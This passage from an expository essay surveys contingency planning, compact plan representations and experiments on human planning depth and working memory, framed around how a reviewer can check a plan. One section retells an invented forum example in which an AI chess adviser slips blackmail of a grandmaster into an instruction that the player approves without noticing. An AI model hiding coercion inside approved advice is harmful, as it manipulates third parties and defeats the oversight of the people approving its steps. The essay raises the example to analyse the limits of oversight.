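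- A balanced plan has at most *k* branch points on every path from start to finish. With two outcomes at each branch point and *k* = 5, it can have 31 branch points in all.

The linear form is probably the easiest for mission staff to read, because they can follow the main line and look at each exception separately. Meuleau and Smith call the balanced form "a bit contrived", but it makes their algorithm simplest.

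The algorithm stacks copies of the planning problem in levels, one for each number of branches still available. On every level, ordinary actions change the world but give the planner no information. An action called observe-and-branch reveals the current observation, starts a separate branch for each possible reading and moves the planner down one level. This action takes no time, and no action leads back up. On the bottom level there are no branches left, so the plan must finish with a fixed sequence of actions. The algorithm solves this level first, by backward induction over the planner's possible beliefs, and uses the results to determine when branching is worthwhile on the level above.

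One of their test problems has a tiger behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward's door earns 6 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 10. Listening costs 1 point and points to the tiger's true position 85% of the time. After the player opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door. Opening a door blindly loses 2 points on average, so a player whose plan has no branches does best to listen at every step and never open anything. For a game of three steps, these probabilities and scores give the following best plans:

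| Branch points allowed | Best plan | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Listen three times | −3 |
| One | Listen, open the door that sounds safe, listen | 1.6 |
| Two in all | Listen. If the tiger sounds as if it is on the right, open the left door, then listen. If it sounds as if it is on the left, listen again, and open the right door only if it still does | 1.73 |
| Two on each path | Listen twice, and open a door only if both sounds agree | 1.86 |

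The first branch adds 4.6 points. The last plan has three branch points, and the second and third together add only about a quarter of a point. In a problem like this one, a plan short enough to read loses very little. The loss may be larger in other problems, and a planner usually can't tell how much a cap lowers the score without also solving the problem under a looser one.

The search itself can take a lot of computation. In the general form, the algorithm must consider every way of sharing the remaining branch points among the new branches. Suppose that a rover's battery gauge has eight possible readings and the plan may have five branch points. If each branch point has a separate branch for every reading, the algorithm must consider 330 versions of the first branch point. There are 1,270 versions if a branch point instead sorts the readings into any two groups, and 35 if it can only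 compare the charge with a threshold. A threshold such as "if the battery is above half" is also the easiest condition for a person to read, so this restriction helps the staff as well as the computer.

Meuleau and Smith compared their algorithm with a program that tried every plan. Theirs was much faster on the tiger problem and on a small maze. It was slower on an empty 10-by-10 grid because it works out the best plan for every possible belief about the robot's position. A robot starting from a known square can reach only a few squares in a short time, so most of those plans are never needed.

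### Splitting the problem into parts

Suppose the organisers of an outdoor concert list twenty things that might go wrong, such as a generator failing or a caterer not arriving. A tree with a branch for every combination of these problems has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, branches. But if the right response to each problem is the same whatever else has happened, twenty rules such as "if the generator fails, fetch the spare" cover every combination. The organisers can read all twenty in a few minutes.

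Now suppose that there is only one van. Each of those two rules works by itself, but the organisers can't follow both at once. To find every such conflict between two rules they must check 190 pairs, and some conflicts may appear only among three rules, of which there are 1,140 sets. If a group of problems interacts so thoroughly that each combination needs its own response, the organisers need a table for that group. The total number of table entries depends on the size of the groups:

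| How the twenty problems interact | Entries |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| In ten groups of two | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| In four groups of five | 4 × 32 = 128 |
| In two groups of ten | 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 |
| All together | 1,048,576 |

The plan stays readable while the groups are small, even if there are many of them. A large group may also follow a short rule. For example, the organisers could rank all the jobs that need the van and always send it to the most urgent one. This adds one list to the plan instead of a million entries. But a fixed ranking will sometimes be wrong, such as when two small jobs on the same road together matter more than one large job.

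If each problem has a 5% chance of happening, independently of the others, then at most two will happen on 92% of days. Organisers who check each rule on its own and every pair of rules will be ready for most concerts. But a storm can knock out the generator, block the gate and delay the caterer all at once, which makes the combinations they didn't check much more likely than calculated.

In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat spreads quickly among the cubicles in a room but slowly from one room to another. An engineer can therefore ignore the other rooms when studying one over a short period. Over a longer period, she has to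 include them, but she needs only their average temperatures.

The concert organisers can use the same approach. Each stage's crew deals with its own problems, and the central office tracks a few totals, such as the power used across all stages. This goes wrong if the office tracks the wrong totals, or if weak links between the stages add up unnoticed. One more heater is harmless at any one stage, but if every crew plugs one in, together they could overload the supply. Someone who checks each part of a plan separately is therefore also assuming something about how the parts affect one another, and that assumption needs its own check.

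### Short descriptions of long plans

A planner can also replace a long plan with a short set of instructions for producing it. One way is to let the instructions refer to what the agent knows. In an example from *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013), an engineer follows the same two instructions for each of a system's three components in turn. If she doesn't know whether the component works, she tests it, and if she knows it doesn't work, she repairs it.

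Suppose she knows at first only that component 1 works only if components 2 and 3 both work, and that at least one of those two is broken. She can infer that component 1 is broken, so she repairs it without testing it. She then tests component 2. If it works, component 3 must be broken, so she repairs that without a test too. If component 2 is broken, she repairs it and has to test component 3.

A standard plan can branch only on the result of the latest test, so its author has to make these inferences beforehand and write them in as branches. With three components, this plan is still short, but it works for only one state of initial knowledge, while the engineer's instructions work for any.

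A standard plan can be exponentially longer than a knowledge-based program that does the same job. Lang and Zanuttini describe a short knowledge-based program that runs for 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> − 1 steps before stopping, which for *n* = 5 is over four billion steps. A standard plan of similar length can't run for that long without repeating itself, because its next step depends only on its place in the instructions and the values of a limited number of facts. If the same combination comes up twice, the plan loops forever.

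To follow the short instructions, the engineer has to reason from what she knows as she works. This can be very hard, while following a standard plan takes almost no thought. The short instructions are also harder to check. Verifying that a knowledge-based program with loops always reaches its goal is at least as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE, so it can take exponential memory. A supervisor might understand every line of such a program and still have no practical way to confirm that it works.

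Another way to shorten a plan is to use macros, which are named sequences of actions that can include other macros. In the Towers of Hanoi, moving twenty disks means moving nineteen to the spare peg, moving the largest, and then moving the nineteen on top of it. At most 114 macros of three lines each describe all 1,048,575 moves. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, point out that a reader can look up any step of a macro plan without going through the earlier ones. For example, the largest disk moves at step 524,288, so step 700,000 is step 175,712 of the second nineteen-disk macro. Repeating this calculation at most twenty times identifies the move.

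A good short description can also explain a plan. In one of Bäckström and Jonsson's examples, almost the whole plan alternates between actions that advance a counter and actions that show some condition fails. An engineer would learn more from "Go through every case and show that it fails" than from any list of the steps. Bäckström and Jonsson suggest that planning programs could look for such patterns automatically, since hardly anyone could make sense of an exponentially long plan in full.

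Most long plans, however, have no short description. Bäckström and Jonsson prove this with a counter that must go from 0 to 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 in single steps. At each step the planner also sets a switch to on or off, which has no effect on the goal. With *n* = 10, every plan has 1,023 steps and there are 2<sup>1,023</sup> plans, one for each sequence of switch settings. Specifying one of them generally takes 1,023 binary digits, one for each step. One of these plans is "count, and leave the switch off", but a planner that chose among them at random would almost certainly choose one that nobody could summarise.

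Some planning problems may have no plan with a short description that lets a reader look up any step quickly. Another construction is a problem whose only plan works through every logical formula of a certain size and reports, at a known step for each, whether any assignment of true/false values makes the formula true. With such a description, a reader could quickly answer this famously hard question for any of those formulas. If every solvable planning problem had such a description, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, so some problems probably have none.

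A short description is more likely to exist if it only has to produce the plan's steps in order. Bäckström and Jonsson left open whether all solvable problems have plans with short descriptions of this kind. But they proved that if they all do, checking whether such a description is correct is roughly as hard as solving the planning problem itself. An overseer can skip this check if the method that produced the description guarantees its correctness, but then she is relying on the method.

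In *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems*, Liberatore applies the same reasoning to two-player games, where a full solution is a contingency tree. Some of these trees have a short description, just as a five-line program can describe a count from 0 to 128. If a game's tree has no short description, the player can't have the whole tree before the game starts.

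### Approving a planner

The LessWrong post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a fictionalised conversation about asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer. Commenters tried its argument on easier tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster. One suggested that a sensible answer from the AI would be to open with a pawn, look at the board, and then ask it for another plan. The commenter noted that the AI wouldn't list replies to everything the grandmaster might do, because the list would be too large. If the grandmaster has thirty possible replies each time, a plan for ten moves has about 20 trillion decision nodes.

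That answer fits in a sentence, and the person can understand all of it. But it contains only one chess move and an instruction to come back, so by accepting it she has agreed to very little about the rest of the game. She has really approved the planner that will choose the later moves. The clerk who checked the traveller's plan could compare every possible arrival time with 11.45, but the chess player has no such list. She can look at how the AI did in earlier games and refuse any move she dislikes, but if it plays better than she does, some of the moves she refuses would have won.

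The commenter then imagined an AI that searches for whatever is most likely to work. Such an AI might allow for the risk that the player will fall ill or become overconfident and ignore its advice. It therefore tells her to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, and then to come back for another plan. The grandmaster realises that the AI knows about an affair and will expose him if he wins, so he tries to lose gracefully. The player has read and approved the whole instruction without seeing that it was blackmail. The example is invented and assumes an AI that knows about the affair and is willing to use it, but it shows that approving one step at a time protects the player only if she can tell what each step will do.

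Another commenter replied that a system that pursued its goal this way might do the job better, but that a much more limited system could still do it very well. Ordinary chess programs support this claim, since they beat grandmasters without using blackmail.

Bäckström and Jonsson proved that no program can quickly supply the steps of a working plan, one after another, for every solvable planning problem, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In the problems they used for the proof, the first action commits the plan to showing either that some setting of a formula's variables makes it true or that none does, and the remaining actions carry out the demonstration. A planner that could always choose the first action quickly could therefore quickly determine whether such a setting exists, which is the hard question. So an adviser that always answers promptly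 must sometimes fail or be limited to problems with some helpful structure.

Prompt answers can also be of little use. For problems in which every action can be undone, Bäckström and Jonsson describe a short program that always supplies the next action on time. It repeatedly has the user make a pointless move and then reverse it while a slow planner works out the next useful step in the background. Every instruction is legal and the plan eventually succeeds, but this may take exponentially long. Someone who saw only a few of the instructions couldn't tell whether the planner was making progress.

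A chess player can at least restrict what the planner outputs. A third commenter on the forum observed that people can describe all the legal moves, so they can build a program that outputs only those moves and never the word "Madrid". The organisers of the concert could restrict a planner to their twenty rules in the same way. But someone who wants a plan for curing cancer can't list the acceptable steps in advance, because she would already need to know much of what she was asking for.

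## Experiments: how people plan through branching choices

People rarely draw a contingency tree before they act, so psychologists have to infer which branches people considered from the choices they made. A common method is to write several planning programs that differ in one respect, such as how far ahead they look, and see which program's choices best match a given person's. The resulting estimate depends partly on which programs the researchers tried.

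### How far ahead people look

Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) used a mobile phone puzzle in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path with a finger across a grid with some links missing, collecting every gem without passing through any point twice. They could back up and try again, but quicker solutions earned more points. The researchers recruited 160 people online and analysed data from the 65 who attempted at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

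Depth in this study means the number of gems a player considers at once. Suppose gem A is one step from the start, and gem B is just beyond it in a dead end. Gem C is on a loop that leaves the start in another direction and comes back to A. A player who always heads for the nearest gem takes A, then B, and is stuck. Looking two gems ahead doesn't help, because A and then B is also the shortest way to collect two. She has to consider all three to see that she must go round the loop to take C first, then A and B, so this puzzle needs a depth of three. The study's puzzles needed depths from one to eight.

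Eluchans and colleagues wrote eight planners, one for each depth, and ran each one 500 times on every puzzle. They compared the number of gems the planners collected with the number people collected before first backing up. For each group of puzzles, the planner with exactly the required depth was most often the best fit. A planner that adjusted its depth to the puzzle also fitted better than any fixed-depth planner. Both results suggest that people look further ahead when a puzzle requires it.

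The evidence is weaker for the hardest puzzles, where people's choices were more erratic. When the researchers let the planners make occasional random moves, the adjustable planner no longer fitted people's choices better than one that always looked eight gems ahead. The study also does not show how people find the right depth. They might judge it from a glance at the grid, or start with a short plan and extend it until it works. Players often preferred well-connected points to the shortest route, which makes sense if they may have to replan.

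According to studies collected by Eluchans and colleagues, top chess players look 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and 6.8 to 9.1 at most. Another study put the average for grandmasters at 13.8. Chess is hard to model precisely, so researchers have often relied on what players say they are thinking.

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chose a simpler game. Two players take turns to place pieces on a board of four rows by nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 10<sup>16</sup> unfinished positions. The researchers' model of a player gives each position a quick score by counting patterns, such as three in a row with the fourth square empty. It then explores whichever line of play looks best so far and drops moves that score too badly. Sometimes it overlooks a pattern altogether,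 as people do. After fitting the model to each of 40 people, they found that it correctly predicted 41% of moves it hadn't yet seen. In a smaller experiment with an eye tracker, players tended to look at the squares the model was exploring.

The fitted model usually searched four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, or two to three of the person's own. Thirty people who practised over five sessions gained about a quarter of a move per session. They also overlooked fewer patterns, which contributed slightly more to their improvement than the extra depth did. Data from 1,000 users of a mobile app showed both trends. In another experiment, players with 20 seconds per move looked further ahead than players with five, but they also overlooked more patterns and played no better.

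Players report planning fewer moves ahead than the model's estimate of four to six. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that their model plans the first few moves concretely and later ones more loosely, and that it often keeps searching after it has settled on a move. The trend with practice is probably more reliable than the estimate of four to six moves.

These players had time to get to know the game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people who were new to a game. They devised 121 board games by varying the board size and rules. In some, for example, completing a line loses the game. More than 1,000 people took part.

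In one experiment, 302 people played a few of these games once each. A program that looks only one move ahead fitted their 9,892 moves better than a program that looks about five ahead. The one-move program scores each possible move by how much it helps the player's own line and how much it blocks the opponent's. It fitted people's moves best in 37 of 41 games. It did less well on noughts and crosses, which most people already know, and on some games where completing a line loses. Near the end of a game, when fewer moves were left to consider, programs that look further ahead fitted about as well.

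Another 238 people read the rules and estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw, and how likely the first player was to win otherwise. Their answers were close to those of a program that simulates about six games, choosing every move by looking one move ahead. This program explained 81% of the variation in people's estimates between games, compared with 65% for the deeper program, and ran about 700 times faster. People's estimates were fairly accurate for the 78 games where the researchers could calculate the right answer.

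Playing six games through in the mind covers very few branches of the tree but follows each a long way. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022) calculated in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* that this is usually a good use of limited effort. The planner in their model faces an endless tree and can inspect only a fixed number of points, all chosen in advance, before picking a path. It generally does best by inspecting few options at each stage and looking far ahead. Inspecting many options near the start is better only if the planner can inspect few points and good ones are rare, and even then the advantage is small. However, the calculation assumes that every step brings some reward or loss, while a board game has only a final result.

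### Which branches people leave out

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Huys, Eshel and colleagues asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, each of two keys led to a different box, and every move won or lost money. The volunteers had to make as much as they could in a set number of moves, between two and eight. Eight moves allow 256 sequences. The best moves won 140 and the ordinary ones won or lost 20. The worst moves lost 70 for one group of volunteers, 100 for another and 140 for the third.

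Suppose one route loses 70, wins 140 and then loses 20, for a total gain of 50. Another wins 20, loses 20 and wins 20, for a gain of 20. The first route is better, but a player who stops considering it at the loss of 70 won't notice the 140 that follows. If the first loss is 140 instead, that route ends 20 down, and the player misses nothing by dropping it. Huys and colleagues arranged their boxes on the same principle, so that pruning at large losses cost players money in two groups but not in the group that could lose 140, where an equally good route always avoided the loss.

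The model gave each volunteer one probability of giving up on a route after an ordinary move and another after a large loss. The second probability was higher for 40 of the 46 volunteers. It was about the same in all three groups, so people gave up on routes after a large loss about as often even when doing so reduced their earnings. The group whose large loss was only 70 gave up the most income this way.

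People's tendency to dislike losses more than they like equal gains doesn't seem to explain the pruning by itself. The volunteers did treat the largest losses as about 1.4 times as important as the largest gains, but even when Huys and colleagues allowed for this, the model that also pruned after large losses fitted better. They compare the pruning to a reflex, though the volunteers didn't always prune. The volunteers often accepted a large loss at the start of a short problem, but tended to avoid the same three moves when these came later in a longer one.

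Each of these moves had only one possible result. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, added actions with uncertain results. They tested 57 people aged 18 to 35 and 50 people aged 65 to 75 on a game in which a spaceship visits planets that add or use up fuel. Players took three actions in each round. A "move" always took the player to the next planet. A "jump" aimed at a particular planet further away but could land on either of its neighbours. Without asteroids on the screen, a jump reached its target 90% of the time and each neighbour 5% of the time. With asteroids, the figures were 50% and 25%.

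Each step therefore has four possible results, one for a move and three for a jump, so three steps have 4³ = 64 possible sequences. A player who assumes that every jump will hit its target has to consider only two results per step, or eight sequences. In simulations, a planner that made this assumption did as well as a full planner in calm conditions. With asteroids, it scored 89 on a scale where random play scores 0 and full planning scores 100.

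This kind of pruning fitted people's choices better than full planning did, in both age groups and both conditions. When there were asteroids, people apparently ignored outcomes that together happened half the time. This was workable because they could replan after a bad landing. They also spent less time thinking before their first action when there were asteroids. Sass and colleagues suggest that people were saving effort for the replanning they expected to do.

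The younger group looked about 2.2 steps ahead and the older group about 1.5, out of a possible three. People who looked further ahead generally scored higher. Both groups undervalued risky actions. According to the fitted model, younger people valued a 90% chance of 100 points at 75 points, and older people valued it at 36. The model fitted older people less well, so their figures are less certain.

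Ignoring a 5% branch was safe in this game because a bad landing spoiled only one of 140 rounds. In an emergency plan, such a branch might lead to the outcome the plan is meant to prevent.

### Planning one's own next choice

A contingency plan also has to take account of the planner's own later choices. Deng and colleagues designed their trees so that people who ignored those choices would give themselves away. A smaller tree can illustrate the idea. The player first goes left or right. She then draws a ball, which is equally likely to be blue or red, and chooses between two prizes:

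| First choice | Prizes if the ball is blue | Prizes if the ball is red |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 or 1 | 9 or 2 |
| Right | 10 or 9 | 3 or 2 |

If she plans ahead, she knows that she will take the larger prize of each pair. Going left will give her 10 or 9, and going right will give her 10 or 3, so she goes left. If she doesn't think about her second choice, she sees prizes of 1, 2, 9 and 10 on the left and 2, 3, 9 and 10 on the right, so she goes right. Her attitude to risk makes no difference in either case, because if you rank each side's prizes from worst to best, the side she chooses is at least as good at every rank.

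The real trees had another draw after the second choice, which gave each tree 16 outcomes. The 50 participants made the best final choice 96% of the time but the best first choice 44% of the time. The number of prizes didn't seem to be the problem, because people picked the better gamble 91% of the time when Deng and colleagues removed the second choice, leaving two gambles with eight prizes each.

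A score of 44% could come from a mix of planners and non-planners, or from people who were mostly guessing. To tell which, the researchers showed each tree several times with its parts rearranged and checked whether people chose consistently. They estimated that 30% of participants had preferences that fitted backward induction at the start, and 49% did in the second half of the experiment. They also estimated that the rate of slips fell from 22% in the first half to 15% in the second. These figures imply that people made the best first choice 39% of the time at first and 49% later, an average of 44%.

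A second analysis used models in which a person repeatedly imagines travelling through the tree. Models in which the person plans the second choice best fitted 52% of participants. The other 48% seemed to treat their own future choice as a coin toss. Most people also settled for less evidence when planning than when making a final choice.

More people planned when there was less to work out. In some trees, the researchers replaced one of the two final gambles at each decision node with a sure payment equal to the gamble's average value, and the share of best first choices rose to 58%.

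### Whether uncertainty itself makes reasoning harder

Someone who must allow for two possible cases has more to calculate than someone who faces one, and also doesn't know which case is real. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) separated these two difficulties in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*.

In their uncertain problem, a firm is worth either 20 or 120, with equal chances, and the buyer names a price without knowing which. If her price is at least the firm's value, she buys the firm at that price and receives one and a half times its value. If her price is too low, nothing happens. In the certain problem there are two firms, one worth 20 and one worth 120, and she names a single price for both. Only two prices are worth considering:

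| Price | Profit on a firm worth 20 | Profit on a firm worth 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | No sale, so 0 | 10 |
| 120 | 30 − 120 = −90 | 180 − 120 = 60 | −30 |

In the certain problem, she receives the total profit. In the uncertain one, she receives the profit for the actual value, doubled so that the average is the same. The arithmetic is the same in both, and 20 is the better price unless she is very fond of risk.

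*Online Appendices for "Failures in Contingent Reasoning"* reports that in problems like this, people offered exactly the lower value 54% of the time with two certain firms and 43% with one uncertain firm. In later rounds the two values were close together, such as 50 and 60, and the higher price was better regardless of the buyer's attitude to risk. Twice as many people got both kinds of round right with two certain firms as with one uncertain firm.

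The researchers then asked each person to write advice for a future player. People who had faced two certain firms were much more likely to mention all four results in the table. Controlling for this removed more than half of the difference between the groups. Uncertainty seems to make people less likely to go through the cases at all, even when there are only two. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found a similar effect in a second, quite different task.

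Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, call mistakes of this general kind failures of contingent thinking. Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, found that people often chose differently when the wording of a problem directed them to the cases where their choice mattered. Someone reading a contingency plan could do something similar by imagining that every branch will happen, each to a different traveller, and asking how each one fares. These experiments didn't test that on plans, but it would take little effort to try.

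### Counting the cost of thinking

Some psychologists argue that people who leave out branches are planning well, given what thinking costs them. In this view, called resource-rational analysis, a planning strategy is worth the reward it brings on average minus the cost of the thinking it requires. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, write this as

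worth = *E*[*R*] − *λE*[*N*],

where *E*[*R*] is the average reward from carrying out the resulting plan, *E*[*N*] is the average number of planning steps, and *λ* is the cost of one step. This resembles the economists' reply to Simon that satisficing is still maximising once thinking has a price.

Thinking is normally invisible, so Consul and colleagues used a task that makes people plan through mouse clicks. A map shows several paths with hidden rewards. Each click reveals one reward and costs a fee. The player can click as often as she likes before setting off but not afterwards.

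Suppose there are three paths, and each is equally likely to win or lose 10 points. A player who picks one without looking gets 0 on average. If she looks at one path first, she takes it if it is good and otherwise picks one of the other two unseen. She then gets 10 half the time and an average of 0 the other half, or 5 overall. If the first path is bad, looking at a second improves her prospects by another 5. If both are bad, she should take the third without looking, because she would take it whatever she saw, or do no better by switching. Four strategies compare as follows:

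| Strategy | Average reward | Average clicks | Worth at 1 point a click | Worth at 6 points a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look at one path | 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Look at a second only if the first is bad | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 | −1.5 |
| Look at all three | 7.5 | 3 | 4.5 | −10.5 |

Looking at all three paths brings no more reward than stopping early and takes twice as many clicks. If clicks are expensive, the best strategy is to choose without looking. A player who ignores two thirds of the map may therefore be using the best strategy.

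Several of the experiments fit this account. People solving the gem puzzles generally looked about as far ahead as they needed to, and planning further on the easy ones would have wasted time. Four-in-a-row players didn't look as far ahead when they had less time. In the space game, ignoring unlikely landings cut the work by seven eighths, and in calm conditions it did not hurt a simulated player's performance. First-time players of a board game had good reason not to search deeply, since they could judge most games fairly well without it.

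Pruning at large losses fits the resource-rational account less well. In the example with the loss of 70, thinking the route through to its end takes two more steps and gains the player 30 points. This is worthwhile unless she would give up more than 15 points to avoid each step. When the loss is 140, the same two steps gain her nothing. Resource-rational players would therefore have pruned less in the group that could lose 70, but Huys and colleagues found no such difference.

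A defender of the theory could reply that large losses usually do mark bad routes outside the laboratory, and that checking for exceptions also takes effort. That may be true, but both claims need independent evidence, because almost any habit can count as rational if the theorist is free to assume whatever mental effort and environment would justify it. People's undervaluing of risky jumps is even harder to defend, since it saved them no planning and lost them points.

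The experiment with the firms also fits the theory poorly. Both versions require calculating the same four profits, so if each step takes a fixed amount of effort, the theory predicts that people will do equally well on both. A theorist could assume that each step takes more effort under uncertainty, but would then have to explain why the same subtraction is harder when the firm is only a possibility.

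Consul and colleagues wrote a program that searches for efficient strategies in the clicking task. The program first chooses a destination and then plans a path there. People trained to use these strategies did significantly better on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead. The strategies people used without training therefore left room for improvement, though discovering a better one unaided also takes effort.

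A more basic difficulty, which also applies to a cap on branches, is that people can't tell exactly how much a simplification worsens their plan without also solving the fuller problem. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that doing both takes more effort than never simplifying. Sass and colleagues had the same doubt about their own finding, and thought people might just react to low probabilities without weighing anything up.

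Chen and colleagues propose that people simplify a problem as they plan. In their model, someone planning a route through a maze starts with almost no walls in mind. As she imagines moving towards the goal, she looks just ahead of her imagined position and notes a wall only when it is about to get in the way. She gradually forgets walls she no longer needs. The researchers tested the model on data from earlier experiments, including two in which people had to uncover each wall with a mouse. Its predictions of which walls people would uncover had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with what they did, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for a rival model that picks out the most useful walls by optimisation.

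This method needs no calculation of what to leave out, but it relies on the maze's walls staying in view and mattering only when the traveller is close to them. Parts of a contingency plan often matter before anyone reaches them. The concert organisers' two rules that both required the van might be pages apart, and someone who looked only at the next step wouldn't notice the conflict until the van had left.

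### What small laboratory trees leave out

A task can be too small to reveal differences in planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) studied people with damage to a part of the frontal lobe that often disrupts planning in daily life. Ten such patients played four-in-a-row worse than healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Judging by the fitted model, they looked less far ahead and overlooked more. The researchers had also tested 30 patients with damage to this area on a common laboratory task with only two steps, and found no difference between the groups and little sign of planning even among healthy people.

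The measures of depth also don't establish a general limit, or show how many stages a plan can have before a supervisor loses track of it. The games count depth in different units. Collecting one gem can take several steps across the grid, and a move in four-in-a-row may be the opponent's. The space game stopped at three actions, so its players couldn't show a greater depth.

Nearly all the participants worked alone for modest rewards, on problems that took seconds or minutes. A team with a week, paper and a computer might do far better, or might divide up the work so that nobody noticed how the parts interacted. The experiments also dealt with chances of 5% or more, which people could learn from experience, unlike a one-in-100,000 chance of failure.

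Participants were also choosing their own actions, whereas an overseer usually has to judge someone else's plan. A player in the clicking task can stop as soon as she finds a good path, but a reviewer who has to confirm that a plan never fails must check every branch, including the unlikely ones and those that continue after a large loss. People in these experiments tended to skip such branches when planning for themselves, but the experiments didn't test whether they would also skip them when asked to check a plan.

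## Experiments: how much of a system a person can hold in mind

Anyone who reviews a plan has to keep some of its parts in mind while comparing them with others. Since the 1950s, psychologists have been measuring how many parts people can hold in mind at once. The usual estimate is now three to five, but what counts as one part depends on what the person already knows.

### From seven items to four

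Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared two kinds of experiment. In one, listeners heard a tone and had to identify it from a known set. They rarely confused two or three tones, but made many mistakes when the set had more than five or six. Miller measured this limit in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Listeners managed about 2.5 bits per judgement, enough to tell about six tones apart, and adding more tones to the set didn't raise this figure.

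In the other kind of experiment, people heard a list and repeated it back. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five English words. Five words carry far more bits than nine binary digits, so bits are the wrong unit for this limit. Miller proposed counting "chunks", meaning units the person already knows. People can therefore remember more by recoding a list into fewer chunks. Someone who knows a code for groups of three binary digits can remember 110010111001 as 6271. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised such codes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits.

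Later researchers thought seven was too high, because people silently rehearse a list and group its items as they listen. Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the limit without these aids at three to five meaningful items for young adults. In an experiment by Zhijian Chen and Cowan, people first learned some words in pairs. They then tried to remember lists while saying "the" over and over, which prevented rehearsal. They recalled about three units whether these were single words or learned pairs, so they recalled about twice as many words from the lists of pairs.

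People who exceed the limit often still remember the items but lose track of which one went where. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on randomly chosen words from lists of different lengths. They made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one that hadn't been on it. Someone reading a long emergency plan might similarly remember the spare generator, the van and the locked gate, but confuse what to do about each.

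### Variables that have to be considered together

A reviewer also has to work out how the parts of a plan affect one another. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* describes a measure called relational complexity, the number of things a person must relate to one another in a single decision. Most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that this limit on reasoning is connected to the limit on memory.

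The figure of four for adults rests partly on an experiment with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. These made-up scores show how much people like eight kinds of cake:

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced chocolate | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Iced carrot | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Plain chocolate | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Plain carrot | 6 | 2 | 4 |

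Among iced cakes, the preference for fresh over frozen is 3 points stronger for carrot than for chocolate. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freezing depends on the flavour. Among plain cakes, the preference is only 1 point stronger for carrot, so the interaction between freezing and flavour depends on the icing. This is a three-way interaction. If the three-way interaction differed between rich and low-fat cakes, there would be a four-way interaction. Each further variable doubles the number of scores and adds another level of comparison.

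Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, showed such interactions as bar graphs to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, who were used to reading data of this kind. Participants had to complete sentences to describe the graph correctly. To make sure harder problems didn't just involve more reading, the researchers compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same number of bars and about as much text, and did the same with four-way problems and pairs of three-way problems.

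Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. One participant quoted in *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) said, "I kept losing information", even though participants could look at the graph. A reviewer may therefore be unable to see how five conditions in a plan interact, even with the plan on paper.

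The experiment supports a limit of four more firmly for this task than as a general rule. Only thirty people took part, and some of the difficulty may have come from the amount of material, since a five-way graph has 32 bars. The experiment also tested whether people could grasp an interaction, which is different from calculating one. Someone with a pencil can work out the size of a five-way interaction in 31 subtractions of two numbers each, but might be no better than Halford's participants at explaining what it meant.

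The limit is easy to apply too widely. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* argues that the total number of variables in a system is a misleading measure of difficulty, because only the variables that someone must consider together add to the difficulty. A person controlling a system usually adjusts one input after another. *An alternative to the black box*, which deals with strategies for scheduling jobs, cites the experiment as a reason to let a decision tree test no more than three variables after the first, although a person can follow a decision tree one question at a time.

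The concert organisers in the earlier example can therefore manage twenty separate rules, but may not be able to manage one group of five problems that all affect one another. They could look up any of the 32 entries in that group's table, but they probably couldn't say how the five problems together determine the response unless the entries follow some simpler rule.

### Chunks and what they hide

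*Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways people reduce the number of things they have to consider together. They can split a task into steps and do them in turn, or combine several variables into one chunk. William Chase and Herbert Simon studied chunks in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a chess position for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the same number of pieces stood on random squares, all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

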